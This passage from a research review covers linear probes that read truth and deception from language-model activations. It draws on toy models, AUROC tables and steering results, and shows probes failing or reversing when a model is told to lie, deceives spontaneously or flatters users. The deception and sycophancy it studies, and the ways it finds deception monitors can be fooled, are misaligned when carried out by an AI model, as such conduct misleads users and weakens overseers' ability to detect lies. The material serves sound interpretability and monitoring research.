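Long and colleagues draw on both readings. They take their probe results as a sign that later layers change the choice of word, and their sparse features as a sign that the instruction reshapes the direction for truth. Neither result is enough to decide between the readings. They trained a new probe for each instruction, and when the model is told to lie, the required answer is the opposite of the truth, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other with its labels swapped.

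Transfer succeeds in LLaMA-2-70b's early and middle layers, which supports the idea that the reversal happens late. The failure in later layers doesn't show that the representation of truth changed, because transfer can fail even if that representation stays the same.

Suppose one coordinate of a hidden state represents truth and is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones under both instructions. A second coordinate represents the answer and is $s$ for "True" and $-s$ for "False". A true statement then has the state $(1, s)$ in an honest run and $(1, -s)$ in a lying run. A simple probe fitted to honest runs, using the difference between the mean states for true and false statements, gives the coordinates weights of 1 and $s$. It gives a true statement in a lying run a score of $1 - s^2$.

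| Strength of the answer coordinate, $s$ | Honest probe's score for a true statement in a lying run | Cosine between honest and lying probes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −8 | −0.8 |

As the answer coordinate grows, the probe works at first, then fails, then gives the opposite of the truth, even though the truth coordinate never changes. A probe trained on equal numbers of honest and lying runs would use only the truth coordinate, so it would work however large the answer coordinate became.

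*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) makes this comparison in models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, to report correctly to an ally and falsely to a rival. The letters that stand for 0 and 1 change from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed by recognising one output letter.

The table gives the probes' scores at the final layer on conversations with rivals. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen case with the value 1 above a randomly chosen case with the value 0. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal.

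| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained with allies only | Probe trained with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |

In all three cases, the ally-only probe also reached 1.000 at earlier layers, much like the change in LLaMA-2-70b. The probe trained with both can't compute the value from the answer and the user's role alone, because no weighted sum of those two gives it, so some direct trace of the value must remain.

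That trace could be a copy of the value stated in the prompt, so Jayabahu also tested values the model had to infer by comparing two quantities. In an instructed version of Gemma-2-9B, the probe trained on both contexts stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. However, this model lied less consistently. The joint probes also had about twice as many training examples, so the gain may not come entirely from the mix of contexts.

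Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, 2023) found similar evidence in models trained to make errors whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". Probes in the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer.

Instructions can also change the best direction for reading truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) compared bare statements with the same statements after "Is the following correct?" in models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For simple facts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe directions with and without the question were almost perpendicular, even though the question doesn't call for a false answer. The question also helped probes trained on two-step arithmetic generalise to simple facts. They transferred weakly without it but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it.

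The data suggest that models keep information about the truth and add a separate signal for the answer, though the instruction also affects how best to read the truth from their activations. "Late" is relative here, since the effective patches in LLaMA-2-70b are at layers 19–23, but attention makes most of its direct contribution to the choice between "True" and "False" in layers 45–75. Campbell and colleagues leave open whether the reversed signal represents truth, intent or the answer word.

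### Consequences for truth probes

A truth probe can fail on false answers even when the model still represents the truth. If every training example comes from an honest context, the truth and the required answer always agree, so the probe may learn to detect either one. Jayabahu therefore recommends training on both honest and deceptive contexts where labelled examples exist. Labelled deceptive examples may not be available for monitoring a model that no one has yet found to give false answers.

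Training probes on mixed data also helps in a larger model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that probes trained on one of five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B generalise to the others. But they do poorly on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and on prompts where false statements are expected. A probe trained on all these cases does well on each.

The instruction is also an unreliable label for lying. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that models instructed to deceive did not lie in 29% to 41% of one dataset, depending on model size. A probe trained to separate honest from deceptive instructions may mainly detect the instruction. In one of Jayabahu's controls, such probes still distinguished the instructions when the responses stated no value and so could not be lies.

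Retraining a probe for every prompt can also give a false impression. Jayabahu tested 14 versions of a deceptive prompt on Llama-3.1-8B. On conversations with rivals, retrained probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000, while one fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, both probes scored perfectly on conversations with allies, but on those with rivals the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. But a fixed probe isn't always better. When Jayabahu trained probes on stated values and tested them on inferred ones, their scores fell as low as 0.282.

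Such probes have no standard layer either. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, but selects layer 47 of 64 in Qwen3-32B after testing different layers and instructions.

A probe that detects the truth accurately may still find a signal with little influence on the answer. In the instructed Gemma-2-9B, Jayabahu added probe directions to the hidden states at layer 32 and measured how often the model answered rivals truthfully when the value was 1. The direction from the ally-only probe moved this rate between 16.1% and 92.9%, but the direction from the more accurate joint probe moved it only between 36.5% and 52.4%.

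### False answers without an instruction

When a model is instructed to lie, whether it will deceive is settled before it starts to answer, and the context contains words such as "dishonest". Without that instruction, a model may deceive because the situation gives it an incentive, and the prompt alone may not determine whether it will.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. At layer 35, their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for made-up information and 0.44 for omissions, measured over the response tokens. At the last prompt token, both values were close to zero.

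Probes trained on spontaneous deception reached 98.0% balanced accuracy on instructed deception, but probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 89.3% on spontaneous deception. At the last prompt token, even a probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception scored 53.0%, close to chance. When Luikham trained probes to distinguish the types of deception, those trained on instructed examples recognised only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications.

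Part of the asymmetry may come from the labels. A language model judged whether spontaneous responses were deceptive, while instructed responses were labeled according to the instruction. Steering showed the opposite asymmetry. On prompts without an instruction to lie, adding the instructed direction raised the fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100, compared with 45.9 for the spontaneous direction. The direction that best causes deception may therefore differ from the one that best detects it.

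Sycophancy gives more evidence of shared components. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) patched attention heads one at a time in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. The heads' effects on sycophancy correlated with their effects on instructed lying, with coefficients of 0.49 to 0.93. The researchers' hardware could not run this test on models with 32 billion parameters or more, so it is unclear whether the overlap persists in them.
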